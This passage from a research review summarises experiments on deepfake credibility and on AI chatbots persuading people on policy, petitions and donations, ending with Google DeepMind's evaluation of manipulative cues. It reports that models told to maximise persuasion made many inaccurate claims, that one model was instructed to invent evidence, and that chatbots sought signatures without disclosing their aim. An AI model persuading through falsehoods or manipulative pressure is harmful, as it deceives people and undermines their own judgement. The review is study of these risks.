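Weikmann and colleagues tested whether credibility explained the effect of the deceptive posts on false belief. They found no sign that it did, but the result is hard to interpret. Finding the post credible meant accepting a lie for people who saw a deepfake, but accepting something true for people who saw the authentic clip. Combining these groups could hide a link between credibility and false belief that exists only among people who saw the deepfake.

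The fact-check result suggests that the damage to Pelosi and Buma did not come only from viewers who believed the videos. If it had, reducing belief should have repaired some of it. Viewers may still have felt disgust after learning the video was false. They may also have decided that the politician probably holds similar views, even though the words were invented.

The sleeper effect is another explanation. People sometimes remember what a message claimed but forget why they distrusted it, so its influence grows with time. Weikmann and colleagues suggest that this may apply to deepfakes. But the damage to Pelosi and Buma faded within days, which fits a passing emotional reaction better.

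### Viewers who know that a video is fake

Some people rely on a video even after accepting that it is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, report three preregistered experiments with 673 participants in total. In the first two, a fictional official appeared to admit taking a bribe. In the third, a fictional vegan influencer confessed to eating meat.

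The second and third experiments included a real video of an actor and a deepfake with the same script. Some participants first saw a warning that the video was a deepfake, even when it was real. The table shows the share of participants who judged the person guilty because of what they saw in the video.

| Video | No warning | Warning that it is a deepfake |
|---|---|---|
| Bribe, real footage | 90% | 66% |
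| Bribe, deepfake | 86% | 47% |
| Eating meat, real footage | 83% | 79% |
| Eating meat, deepfake | 88% | 56% |

In a control version of the bribery video, noise from a slot machine drowned out the confession, and only 10% judged Carter guilty based on the video.

Without a warning, the deepfakes were about as convincing as the real footage. The warnings helped, but around half the participants still relied on a video they had been told was fake. Some of them didn't believe the warning. Even among people who agreed that the video was fake, between 45% and 54% used it to conclude that the person was guilty. The warning also reduced the influence of the real bribery video, which could help a guilty politician who dismisses genuine footage as a deepfake.

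These results may overstate what would happen outside an experiment. Participants knew almost nothing else about Carter, and some may have assumed that the man in a story about a confession was meant to be guilty. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that this framing could partly explain the results. They also had no group that read the confession instead of watching it, so their design can compare real with fake footage but can't show whether video influences people more than a written confession would.

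Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, ran two larger experiments, each with 1,250 British residents. Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run. Most then watched a deepfake, made with the AI tool Synthesia, in which a woman claimed she had seen a local politician driving the car. A warning lowered their judgements of his guilt, but not to the control group's level.

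However, the control group read only the accident report, which did not accuse the politician. The difference between the groups therefore includes the effect of hearing any accusation, and the same claim in a local newspaper might also have made people suspect him.

In the second experiment, a voiceover described the woman either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. The difference between these descriptions explained about 10% of the variation in judgements of guilt, compared with 6% for the deepfake warning. Many viewers seem to have treated the video as testimony and judged it partly by who was speaking, even though the woman's statement was fake.

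### Newer video generators

Many of the deepfakes in these experiments had noticeable flaws. The Pelosi and Buma videos used voice actors and contained small visual glitches, and Weikmann and colleagues call their deepfake decent but not flawless. Current generators make far more convincing footage. In January 2026, the AI company Runway showed about 1,000 people a real video and one from its Gen-4.5 model, both starting from the same frame. Fewer than 10% could tell them apart, according to Runway's *The Turing Reel*.

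Much of the 2026 research that names a current video generator tests whether people can recognise AI video, not whether it persuades them. *Synthetic Realities* (2026) tested whether people can distinguish real footage from videos made with LTXV, Wan VACE and Google's Veo 3. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) used Veo 3, Midjourney and OpenAI's Sora 2 to make 21 videos about health, the environment and entertainment, and paired each with a human-made video on the same topic. It found that people's overconfidence in recognising AI video was associated with their intentions to share.

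People who fail to recognise a fake have one less reason to doubt it, so older experiments may underestimate how many people would believe a deepfake today. The finding that fake videos are no more credible than fake text may be especially out of date. Wittenberg and colleagues used real footage, which is as realistic as a deepfake can look, so their results are a rough guide to how much more persuasive than text a perfect fake could be. A flawless fake video of a politician's speech might raise belief that the politician gave it by about 7 points more than a transcript would, but raise agreement with the speech by only 2 or 3 points more.

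The guide is less useful for fake footage of an accident or massacre, which gives people who believe it a direct reason to change their minds about a policy. It also doesn't cover damage to reputations. A politician's supporters may not adopt the views in a fake speech, but they could abandon the politician for expressing them.

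## Chatbots arguing about politics with facts and with stories

A chatbot can argue for a policy by listing evidence or by telling a story about someone the policy affects. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared these approaches in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in Science in December 2025, on a far larger scale than any laboratory study of vividness. Their three experiments gathered 76,977 responses from about 42,000 British adults. Each participant discussed one of 707 political positions with one of 19 language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

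Participants rated the position on a 0–100 scale before and after the conversation. A control group chatted with a model about something non-political, such as whether cats make good pets. Participants could stop after two exchanges without losing pay, but they stayed for an average of seven exchanges and nine minutes.

In the first experiment, a 200-word text written by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points compared with the control group, and a conversation with the same model moved it by 8.8. A month later the effects were 3.0 points for the text and 3.2 for the conversation, so the advantage of conversation may not last.

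### Eight instructions

In each conversation, the model received one of eight instructions, chosen at random. The basic instruction, to be as persuasive as possible, moved opinion by 8.34 points. The table shows how the others compared. The last column gives the average number of fact-checkable claims per conversation in the third experiment.

| Instruction | What the model had to do | Difference from basic (points) | Claims |
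|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Give evidence, studies and expert opinion | +2.29 | 21.8 |
| Mixed | Choose freely among the other strategies | +1.37 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Pile up many kinds of argument and rebut objections | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Norms | Show that other people support the policy | +0.04 | 12.0 |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | Tell emotional stories about sympathetic people | −0.02 | 6.9 |
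| Moral reframing | Connect the policy to the user's own values | −0.78 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Ask questions and listen before arguing | −1.53 | 2.4 |

The information instruction moved opinion by 10.60 points, 27% more than the basic instruction. The storytelling instruction had about the same effect as the basic one, and the average difference between them is unlikely to be more than about half a point in either direction.

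Models that told stories were still persuasive, moving opinion by roughly 8 points. But they did no better than the same models given no advice, and they moved opinion only 2.3 points less than models that used information.

The effect of storytelling varied somewhat across the four sets of conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues report. Storytelling did 0.6 points worse than the basic instruction in the first set, 0.8 better in the second, 0.3 better in the third and 0.8 worse in the fourth. None of these differences is statistically significant, although together they vary slightly more than we would expect by chance. The last set included the newest models, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, so we see no sign that stories became more useful as models improved over those few months.

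Deep canvassing worked poorly for the chatbots, whereas in the doorstep experiments on immigration, exchanging stories worked and arguments alone did not. This may be because the chatbots were already persuasive when they simply argued, and a model that uses its first few messages to ask questions has fewer left for arguments. A model also has no personal experience to offer in return for the user's.

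To check whether the models had followed their instructions, Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o grade 1,000 conversations for each strategy. Under every instruction, the models on average used the assigned strategy more than any other. This suggests that the models told to use stories did so, but it doesn't show whether they told them well. No human graders checked the results.

Personalization, another technique that people often fear, also had little effect. Giving the model information about the user, such as their age, party and reasons for their initial view, made it only 0.43 points more persuasive.

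### What one more claim is worth

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the pattern to information density, the number of fact-checkable claims a model makes in a conversation, true or not. For example, "Three towns that hired crossing guards had fewer accidents" would count as a claim, but "Our children deserve better" would not. GPT-4o counted the claims, and its counts agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages (r = 0.87).

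Comparing the eight instructions, they found that each additional claim went with 0.30 points more persuasion (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.38). For a model that goes from 10 claims to 25, the predicted gain is

(25 − 10) × 0.30 = 4.5 points.

That is about twice the measured gap of 2.29 points between the information and basic instructions, partly because the information instruction usually added fewer than 15 claims. In the first two experiments it added about six, which predicts a gain of just under 2 points, close to the measured gain. In the third it added more than 17, which predicts 5.2 points, but the measured gain was 2.8.

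The individual models' results in the third experiment also suggest that the rule overestimates the value of making very many claims. The table compares the information instruction with the average of the other seven instructions.

| Model | Claims, other instructions | Claims, information | Predicted gain (points) | Measured gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2.9 | 10.9 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
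| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 | 22.3 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 9.4 | 27.8 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 | 35.3 | 6.7 | 2.8 |

Grok-3 made the most claims and fell furthest short of the prediction. Perhaps people stop taking in new facts after the first couple of dozen, or perhaps Grok-3's extra claims were weaker.

Across the eight instructions, the correlation between the number of claims and persuasion is 0.77, but its 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99, or from almost no relationship to an almost perfect one. The interval is wide because there are so few instructions, which also means that a single exception can change the result a great deal. The norms instruction is one such exception. In the third experiment, chatbots given this instruction made nearly three times as many claims as those given the basic instruction, yet they were slightly less persuasive. Facts about how many others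 support a policy may count as claims without giving people much reason to agree.

Other analyses support the link. Differences in the number of claims explain 44% of the variation in persuasion across all versions of the chatbots, and 75% among models that had their developers' own training. Instructions that made participants more likely to say they had learned a lot were also more persuasive (r = 0.90, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.00). This second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a conversation that changes people's minds may also make them more likely to say they learned a lot.

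None of this proves that the claims themselves persuaded people, because the researchers randomly assigned the instructions, not the number of claims. In the information instruction, they also told the model to begin with its strongest evidence, cite experts and answer common misconceptions. A model that did all this with only ten claims might have been just as persuasive.

### More claims, and more false ones

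A second AI model with access to web search rated the accuracy of all 466,769 claims. It judged 81% accurate, and its ratings correlated well with those of the human fact-checkers (r = 0.84).

Models were less accurate when told to provide more information. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% under the other instructions to 62% under the information instruction. The model also made about three times as many claims, so its inaccurate claims rose from about 2 per conversation to about 11. Grok-3's accuracy fell from 73% to 45%.

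The false claims do not seem to explain why these models were persuasive. In one test, Hackenburg and colleagues told a version of Meta's Llama model to invent evidence whenever this would help. This version was no more persuasive than the same model with the ordinary information instruction. But the test was weak, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the versions, models that made more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than models that made the same total number of claims but fewer inaccurate ones.

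To estimate how far a determined campaign could move opinion, the researchers selected the 500 conversations whose combination of model, instruction and training should have been the most persuasive. These moved opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed. The models made 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. An operator who aimed only to persuade could therefore spread a lot of false information without meaning to.

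### Taking the facts away

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., Nature, 2025) tested the role of facts more directly. Before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, voters talked with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. In the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 0–100 scale. In Canada and Poland, the models moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

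The models relied mainly on relevant facts and evidence. When Lin and colleagues stopped a model from using facts, it became far less persuasive. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers controlled whether the model could use facts. But banning facts restricts emotional appeals as well as plain argument, because without facts a model can't describe what a candidate did, whom it hurt or how it affected them.

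*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, a 2025 study by Argyle and colleagues, compared a generic AI message with messages tailored to the reader and with interactive versions that encouraged the reader to think about the argument. All of them changed attitudes by similar amounts. The much larger *Science* experiments did find an advantage for conversation, at least immediately afterwards. Neither tailoring nor interaction is an emotional appeal, so the similar results don't show whether emotional wording matters.

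In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai and colleagues compared messages written by older AI models with messages written by ordinary people, on subjects such as a carbon tax and a ban on assault weapons. Readers found the AI messages more factual and logical, and the human ones angrier and more reliant on stories, but the two were about equally persuasive. The messages differed in many other ways, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of tone from that of content. Still, it suggests that a dispassionate message need not be less persuasive.

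### Against debaters and canvassers

If AI persuades mainly by supplying information, skilled people might still persuade better by being more human. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They had AI models and people argue for the same ten British policies in text chats, without telling participants whether their partner was an AI or a person.

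All the human debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the policies, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

| Persuaders | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
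|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI was more persuasive than every human group. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with a person. In a fourth study, AI also raised more money for charity than the canvassers did.

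During the coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them. They also reread their earlier conversations, with notes on how much each one had persuaded the other person and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages and made about 54% more claims, but their persuasiveness rose by 1 point, which could easily be due to chance.

All the AI models in these three studies had the information instruction, because it had worked best before. The results show that AI using facts can be more persuasive in writing than skilled people, but not how an AI that relied on emotion would have done. The canvassers usually work face to face, and here they couldn't use their voices and faces, which may be a large part of their skill. An emotional appeal may also lose more of its effect than a list of facts does when it is typed.

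### Slowing the AI down

The debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds to write each one. The AI averaged 294 words and replied almost instantly. To find out whether length and speed explained the AI's lead, the researchers ran a version that roughly matched the debaters on both.

The slowed AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the ordinary one and about as persuasive as the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6). Slowing the AI cut the number of claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

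Participants also rated the slowed AI's arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less from it. These two ratings fell the most, by about 12 points each. Ratings of how well participants felt understood and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by about half as much, and the slowed AI seemed more human. If warmth had been the main source of the AI's advantage, we would expect the ratings for feeling understood and enjoyment to have fallen the most.

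The loss of 4.2 points gives another estimate of the effect of adding claims. Going from 12 claims to 37 is about 1.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 2.6 points if the claims explain the entire difference. At that rate, going from 10 claims to 25 would add about 3.4 points instead of 4.5. This fits the sign of diminishing returns in the earlier experiments.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a scale that treats each doubling as equal) explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness and was a better predictor than the number of words. But the slowed AI persuaded people no better than the coached debaters, even though the debaters made about five claims per conversation and the AI still made more than twice as many. Either the debaters chose their facts better, or they did something else that the number of claims doesn't measure.

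It is also unclear why making more claims would be more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues give three possible reasons. Each claim may add a little, a longer list is more likely to include an argument that matters to a particular person, or the number of claims may make the case look strong. In the elaboration likelihood model, the last of these would be a cue, and it would work even on people who never weigh the claims.

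Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People whose partner made a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). So the success of facts over stories doesn't mean that people were reasoning carefully. Many plausible statistics may persuade people without careful thought, just as critics fear a moving story will.

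### When people tell the stories

The storytelling results from the Science experiments might mean that AI is bad at telling stories, not that stories are unpersuasive. The expert comparison offers some evidence on this, because the human persuaders reported how they had argued. In 71% of the human conversations, they said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, and the AI outperformed them by 6.0 points.

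The comparison is rough. The approaches weren't assigned at random, so persuaders may have turned to stories when a conversation was going badly or when they knew few facts about the policy. It also groups stories with listening and appeals to values, both of which did worse than storytelling when chatbots tried them. Still, if personal stories gave people a large advantage in text chats about policy, the comparison would probably have shown some sign of it.

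Emphatic wording may also influence people. Schoenegger and colleagues had linked a language model's advantage over paid human persuaders to its use of maximisers, words such as "absolutely" and "completely". In the expert comparison, however, the AI used fewer of these words than people did, and adjusting for the difference did not reduce its lead. But emphatic words are only a small part of emotional language, and a message can arouse pity or fear without them.

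### Five to ten months later

In September 2026 the researchers asked participants from the first three studies for their opinions again, and 2,782 replied. For most of them, about ten months had passed since the conversation.

The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points but was still detectable.

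A change of nearly 2 points after a single conversation of about 15 minutes is small but unusual, and it suggests that participants weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Long, rapid messages leave readers little time to think of objections, so under the elaboration likelihood model we would expect the AI's effect to fade faster than the human one, but it did not. The AI kept about 14% of its original effect and the human persuaders about 5%, although these shares are too imprecise to show that the AI's influence lasted longer.

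### Are stories weak, or only these stories?

On this evidence, someone who wants a text chatbot to change opinions on policy would do better to ask it for facts than for stories. But these experiments can't show whether emotional or vivid content adds to the effect of the facts, because none of them gave two groups the same facts and varied only how vividly the model presented them.

The instructions in the Science experiments changed many things at once. In the third experiment, the storytelling models made about 7 claims per conversation and the information models about 22. By the rule of 0.30 points per claim, storytelling should have trailed information by 4.5 points. It trailed by 3.6, so the stories made up for at most about a fifth of the missing claims. But by the same rule, storytelling should have slightly beaten the basic instruction, since it produced more claims, and it didn't.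 The rule is too crude to show whether the emotion in the stories helped or hurt.

The mixed instruction is the closest to a test of adding stories to facts, because it let the model use both. It was less persuasive than information alone, but the model also made far fewer claims under it.

A factual claim can also be a vivid detail. The plain appeal for a crossing guard at Mill Road contains one checkable claim, while the vivid one contains several, such as the time of the accident and the colour of the light, so it would score higher on a count of claims. Because information density and concreteness overlap, vivid detail may explain some of the success of information. The information instruction also included the advice to "use analogies to make abstract concepts concrete".

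Stories have the reverse problem. If a chatbot describes a single mother who lost her home, no fact-checker can look her up, so most of what the story conveys may not count as information.

The storytelling instruction was also awkward because it told the model to describe someone it had recently spoken to online, which meant inventing a person. The consent form had warned participants that they might be talking to an AI, so some probably doubted that this person existed. When a canvasser tells a story about her own family, by contrast, the listener can see her and judge whether she means it. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that psychological strategies may work less well for AI than for people, and limit their conclusion to how these models carried them out.

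Better models may tell better stories. The storytelling test ended in May 2025, when GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 were among the most advanced systems. The expert comparison used newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but gave them only the information instruction.

Timing could also matter. In the mock trial with the guacamole, vividness made a difference only after a two-day delay. The chatbot experiments compared the effects of the eight instructions immediately after the conversation. Their one-month follow-up compared conversations with written messages, not stories with facts, so it would have missed a delayed advantage for stories.

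Researchers could test vividness directly by giving a model a fixed list of claims for each policy. The model would state the claims plainly in half the conversations and present them through the experience of a real, named person, with that person's consent, in the other half. A separate count would confirm that both versions contained the same number of claims. Judging by the precision of the third Science experiment, about 4,000 people per version would be enough to detect a 1-point difference, which is well within the size of the studies these researchers already run.

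Even a clear answer would apply only to opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) points out that effects on attitudes do not always match effects on behaviour.

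## Chatbots asking for signatures and donations

The evidence for that mismatch comes from two preregistered experiments on real petitions and donations, reported in the same paper. In total, 14,779 adults living in the UK took part, some in both.

### Real petitions and real money

The first experiment, in September 2025, had 8,000 people each hold a text conversation with one of five AI models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Each person was asked about one of eight campaigns with a real petition, such as Compassion in World Farming's to end the suffering of mother pigs or Save the Children's against rising child poverty. The model had to get the person to sign without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic, such as recycling or artificial sweeteners.

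After the conversation, a window opened with the petition. People who wanted to sign typed their name and email address, which the software sent to the petition's website. These signatures are better evidence than a tick beside "I would sign", because the signers gave a campaign their contact details.

Participants could also donate part of a bonus of between 50p and £4, or raise money for the organisation behind the petition by repeatedly clicking a button. Each click raised 3p, up to a maximum of £3, which took 100 clicks.

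In the first experiment, the persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points. In the second, run in March 2026 with 9,950 people, they raised it by 19.7 points. With an increase that large, if 30 out of 100 people would have signed after a chat about recycling, about 50 would have signed after a persuasive conversation. The second experiment used some newer models and two new petitions on subjects that people in Britain consider especially important, so we can't tell why its effect was larger.

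Both effects are large, but people in the control group had rated the petition in a questionnaire without anyone arguing for it or urging them to sign. The 19.7 points therefore include the effects of explaining the campaign and of asking for a signature. Asking is one of the few fundraising techniques that held up in the review by Bekkers and his colleagues. Neither experiment had a group in which the model only asked for a signature, so we can't tell how much the arguments added.

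### Eight ways to ask for a signature

In the second experiment, the researchers randomly gave the models one of eight strategies, with about 1,000 people for each:

- **Emotional Activation:** The model used vivid imagery, invited people to take the perspective of those affected and presented the problem as an injustice, so that empathy and outrage would move them to act.
- **Implementation Intentions:** It helped people make an "if-then" plan for when, where and how they would sign.
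- **Identity Labeling:** It described the person as someone who acts on their values, so that signing would fit this description.
- **Commitment Escalation:** It asked for agreement in steps, beginning with a shared value and ending with a promise to sign.
- **Anticipated Regret:** It asked people to imagine how they would feel later if they did nothing.
- **Issue information:** It gave facts, evidence and expert findings about the problem.
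- **Impact information:** It gave evidence of what one person's action achieves.
- **Combined:** It read descriptions of all the other strategies and could use any or none of them.

All eight strategies increased signing. The combined strategy had the largest effect (23.7 points), followed by Implementation Intentions (21.2) and Commitment Escalation (20.6). Issue information had the smallest effect (16.2), although it resembles the instruction that changed opinions most in the *Science* experiments.

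Emotional Activation had an effect of between 16.2 and 20.6 points, as did Identity Labeling, Anticipated Regret and impact information. The eight groups were about the same size and the overall effect was 19.7 points, so these four must have averaged about 19.

A moving appeal therefore got more signatures than facts about the issue, but its lead was less than 4.4 points, which is at best borderline statistically significant. With 1,000 people per strategy and about half of them signing, a difference between two strategies has to be roughly 4 points to be significant. The average of 19 suggests a lead of about 3 points, which would fall short. The combined strategy's lead of 7.5 points over issue information is well above that threshold.

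Like the vivid Mill Road appeal, Emotional Activation can also add facts and arguments, so its result does not isolate the effect of vividness.

As in the earlier chatbot research, the two information strategies changed attitudes more than the others did. Emotional Activation was one of the six other strategies, but the comparison pools all six, so it doesn't show how much less effective emotional appeals in particular were.

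Impact information may also prompt more action than information about child poverty, because it explains how a signature would help. Someone can learn a great deal about the problem without seeing this. The letter about Rokia had the same advantage over the statistical letter.

Evidence from social media gives little reason to think that outrage, one of the feelings Emotional Activation aims for, is especially good at producing signatures. *Moral outrage predicts the virality of petitions for change on social media* (Leach et al., 2025) examined posts that linked to petitions. According to Neuroscience News, the data covered more than 1.2 million posts on X and nearly 25,000 petitions on Change.org. Posts that expressed more outrage received more likes and reposts, but outrage did not predict how many people signed. The study was observational, and petitions that make people angry differ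 from other petitions in many ways. Still, someone who counted only reposts would have overestimated how much outrage helped petitions gain signatures.

### Why changing minds and getting signatures can come apart

If people act on their opinions, the versions of a chatbot that change minds most should also collect the most signatures. The researchers tested this by comparing each version's effect on attitudes with its effect on signing. The two effects were almost unrelated in the first experiment (r = 0.05) and not clearly related in the second (r = 0.18). The researchers had not planned this analysis before the first experiment, but they preregistered it for the second.

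Their explanation is that facts persuade people who are not yet convinced, while the extra signatures come mostly from people who already agree. Someone who rates a petition 7 out of 7 before the conversation can't rate it higher afterwards, but may still need prompting to sign it.

Suppose 600 of a town's 1,000 residents already favour a crossing guard at Mill Road. If nobody talks to them, a fifth of the supporters sign a petition for the guard, and nobody else does. Chatbot A gives facts about accidents and wins over 80 opponents, who sign at the same rate as other supporters. Chatbot B asks supporters to sign before they close the window, without making any argument, and half of them do.

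| | People in favour | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 600 | 120 |
| Chatbot A (facts) | 680 | 136 |
| Chatbot B (asks supporters to sign) | 600 | 300 |

Chatbot A raises support by 8 points but signing by only 1.6. Chatbot B raises signing by 18 points without changing anyone's mind, so an opinion survey would show no effect.

Research on elections fits this account. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a summary of experiments in which chatbots argued for candidates, reports that the chatbots were better at persuading a candidate's opponents than at mobilising existing supporters. Supplying facts was one of the strongest predictors of success among 27 strategies. Emotional appeals and explicit calls to vote were less persuasive, and the chatbots used them less. A call to vote gives nobody a reason to prefer one candidate, so it should have little effect on preferences, even if it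 gets supporters to the polls. But the chatbots chose their own strategies in each conversation, so this ranking doesn't show what changed people's preferences.

The low correlations are weaker evidence than they first appear. All eight strategies in the second experiment worked, and their effects on signing were at most 7.5 points apart. Each strategy was tested on about 1,000 people, so each estimate has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Chance could account for up to half of the variation between strategies, and such noise pulls a correlation towards zero even if the two effects are related.

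A correlation across versions of a chatbot is also weak evidence about individuals. People whom a chatbot persuades may well be more likely to sign than people it doesn't. The results do show that the best way to change opinions isn't necessarily the best way to get signatures, since information had an advantage for changing attitudes but none for getting people to sign.

### A chatbot against professional fundraisers

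In the fourth study of their comparison between AI and expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.6 to use impact information, meaning concrete facts about what individual donations to Save the Children achieve. It competed against 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the same charity from 2016 to 2023, collecting £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each.

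The canvassers earned £140 an hour and could win prizes of up to £1,000. They and the AI talked with people by text, typically for about ten minutes. Each person then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. A control group had a non-political conversation before making the same choice.

| | Extra donation per person, compared with the control group | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
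| AI | 21.3p | 16.6p to 26.0p |
| Professional canvassers | 6.6p | 1.5p to 11.6p |

The AI's 14.7p lead came mainly from larger gifts. People who talked with the AI were 6 percentage points more likely to donate than people who talked with a canvasser, and those who donated gave about 13p more on average.

In September 2026, about four and a half months after the conversations, the researchers offered the same people another £1 and let them choose again. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. The difference between their effects was 1.4p, with an interval from −2.2p to 5.0p, which rules out a lasting lead close to the original one.

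The AI had therefore obtained a gift without making people more generous supporters of the charity. That would be a problem for a charity that depends on monthly donations. It matters less for a campaign that needs people to act only once, because a signature still counts after the feeling or argument behind it has faded.

### Did facts beat feelings?

Participants in the donation study did not describe the conversations in a way that suggests facts persuaded better than human warmth, even though the AI was instructed to give facts and the canvassers relied on their own experience.

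Participants rated their conversation partner on 14 statements, two for each of the seven strategies from the petition experiment. The AI scored higher than the canvassers on all seven, including emotional activation. On separate questions, participants also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to.

The AI's largest leads were on helping people form a plan (15.0 points) and asking for commitments in steps (12.6 points). Its lead on impact information, the one thing it was told to provide, was third, at 10.3 points. Perhaps the AI combined the facts with other techniques. People who had just decided to give may also have rated everything about their partner more highly, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced. We can't tell from the ratings which part of the conversation produced the gifts.

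Facts about impact can also be moving. A chatbot might tell a donor that their pound would feed a malnourished child for a day. A fact-checker could verify that claim, but it also brings to mind a hungry child who gets to eat. Removing the emotion would mean leaving out the child, which would also remove most of the information.

The 14.7p gap includes the effects of every difference between Claude and a canvasser typing in a chat window, and speed and message length may have been among those that mattered. The comparison therefore wouldn't isolate the effect of dry facts even if the AI had used nothing else. The donation study also had no group that talked with an AI instructed to use emotion.

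The petition experiment is a better test of factual against emotional appeals, because the same four models carried out every strategy and only the instructions differed. Signing did not clearly differ between Emotional Activation and issue information. Participants could also direct 25p to the organisation behind the petition, to GiveWell (an independent charity evaluator) or to neither. This was a smaller decision than the one in the donation study, and the money did not come out of a bonus they could have kept.

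An appeal's narrative point of view may also matter. Chicago Booth's *Who's asking?* describes an experiment with 345 people in which an AI fundraiser's appeal used either the first or the third person. On average, people were willing to give 69.8 of 100 tokens after the first-person version and 44.8 after the third-person one. That 25-point gap is larger than the AI's whole effect in the donation study, but it reflects what people said they would give rather than what they gave.

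### Paid attention and small favours

Participants in both the petition and donation studies were paid about £12 an hour. Outside a survey, most people could close the window as soon as a chatbot began its appeal. The UK AI Security Institute says it is unclear to what extent people would voluntarily have long, information-dense conversations like these.

AI writes messages almost for free, but reaching people still costs money. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that persuading people is easier than getting their attention. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter once the cost of reaching people is included, a modest saving compared with $100 for traditional campaigning.

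Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that the large effects in experiments have not appeared in the real world. The argument is worth taking seriously, but such effects could be missed, because campaigns have little reason to publish their methods and a few thousand extra signatures would be hard to trace to a chatbot.

Studies that pay people for their attention may also hide an advantage of emotional content, as Taylor and Thompson suspected laboratory tests did, if a moving story keeps people in a conversation they would otherwise leave. To test this, researchers would need a chatbot that people are free to ignore, and would need to count signatures among everyone it approached, including those who left at once.

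The actions also required little effort or money. Signing took a few seconds, and the £1 was money people had just received, like the dollar bills in the experiments with Rokia's letter. The petition researchers name vaccination, diet and news habits as more demanding behaviours that still need testing. Strategies such as planning and stepwise commitment may do well with a petition because supporters have little reason not to sign. Someone deciding whether to give £30 a month has real objections, and facts that answer them could matter more. This is a guess, since neither set of experiments included an action that required much effort or money.

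Finally, every conversation was in text. The "vivid imagery" in Emotional Activation consisted of words, with no photographs or recordings. Adding video might not help much. Hackenburg and colleagues cite the small advantage of political video over text, and a study in which high-quality, nonjudgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. But the research on political video did not measure signatures or donations, and the petition experiments suggest that agreement with a message predicts both poorly.

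## Google DeepMind's test of fear, guilt and other manipulative cues

A chatbot that gets a signature by making someone feel guilty may wrong that person even if the cause is good. The petition experiments counted signatures without examining this. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind tested its Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people and measured propensity and efficacy separately. Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Efficacy is how much people's beliefs or actions change after they talk to it. If the two rose and fell together, a developer could judge how persuasive a model is by counting cues in transcripts.

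### Rational persuasion and manipulation

The cues come from a taxonomy in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024). The paper defines rational persuasion as giving people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It defines manipulation as exploiting biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to weaken people's ability to decide for themselves.

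El-Sayed and colleagues accept that good reasoning takes relevant feelings into account, so this line does not separate reason from emotion. A chatbot may frighten a parent with a true and relevant fact, such as last Tuesday's accident at Mill Road, but it would be manipulating them if it falsely claimed that vans hit children there every week. The line is "hard to sustain in practice" because one speaker often does both, as in their example of a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and also shames a client about their body.

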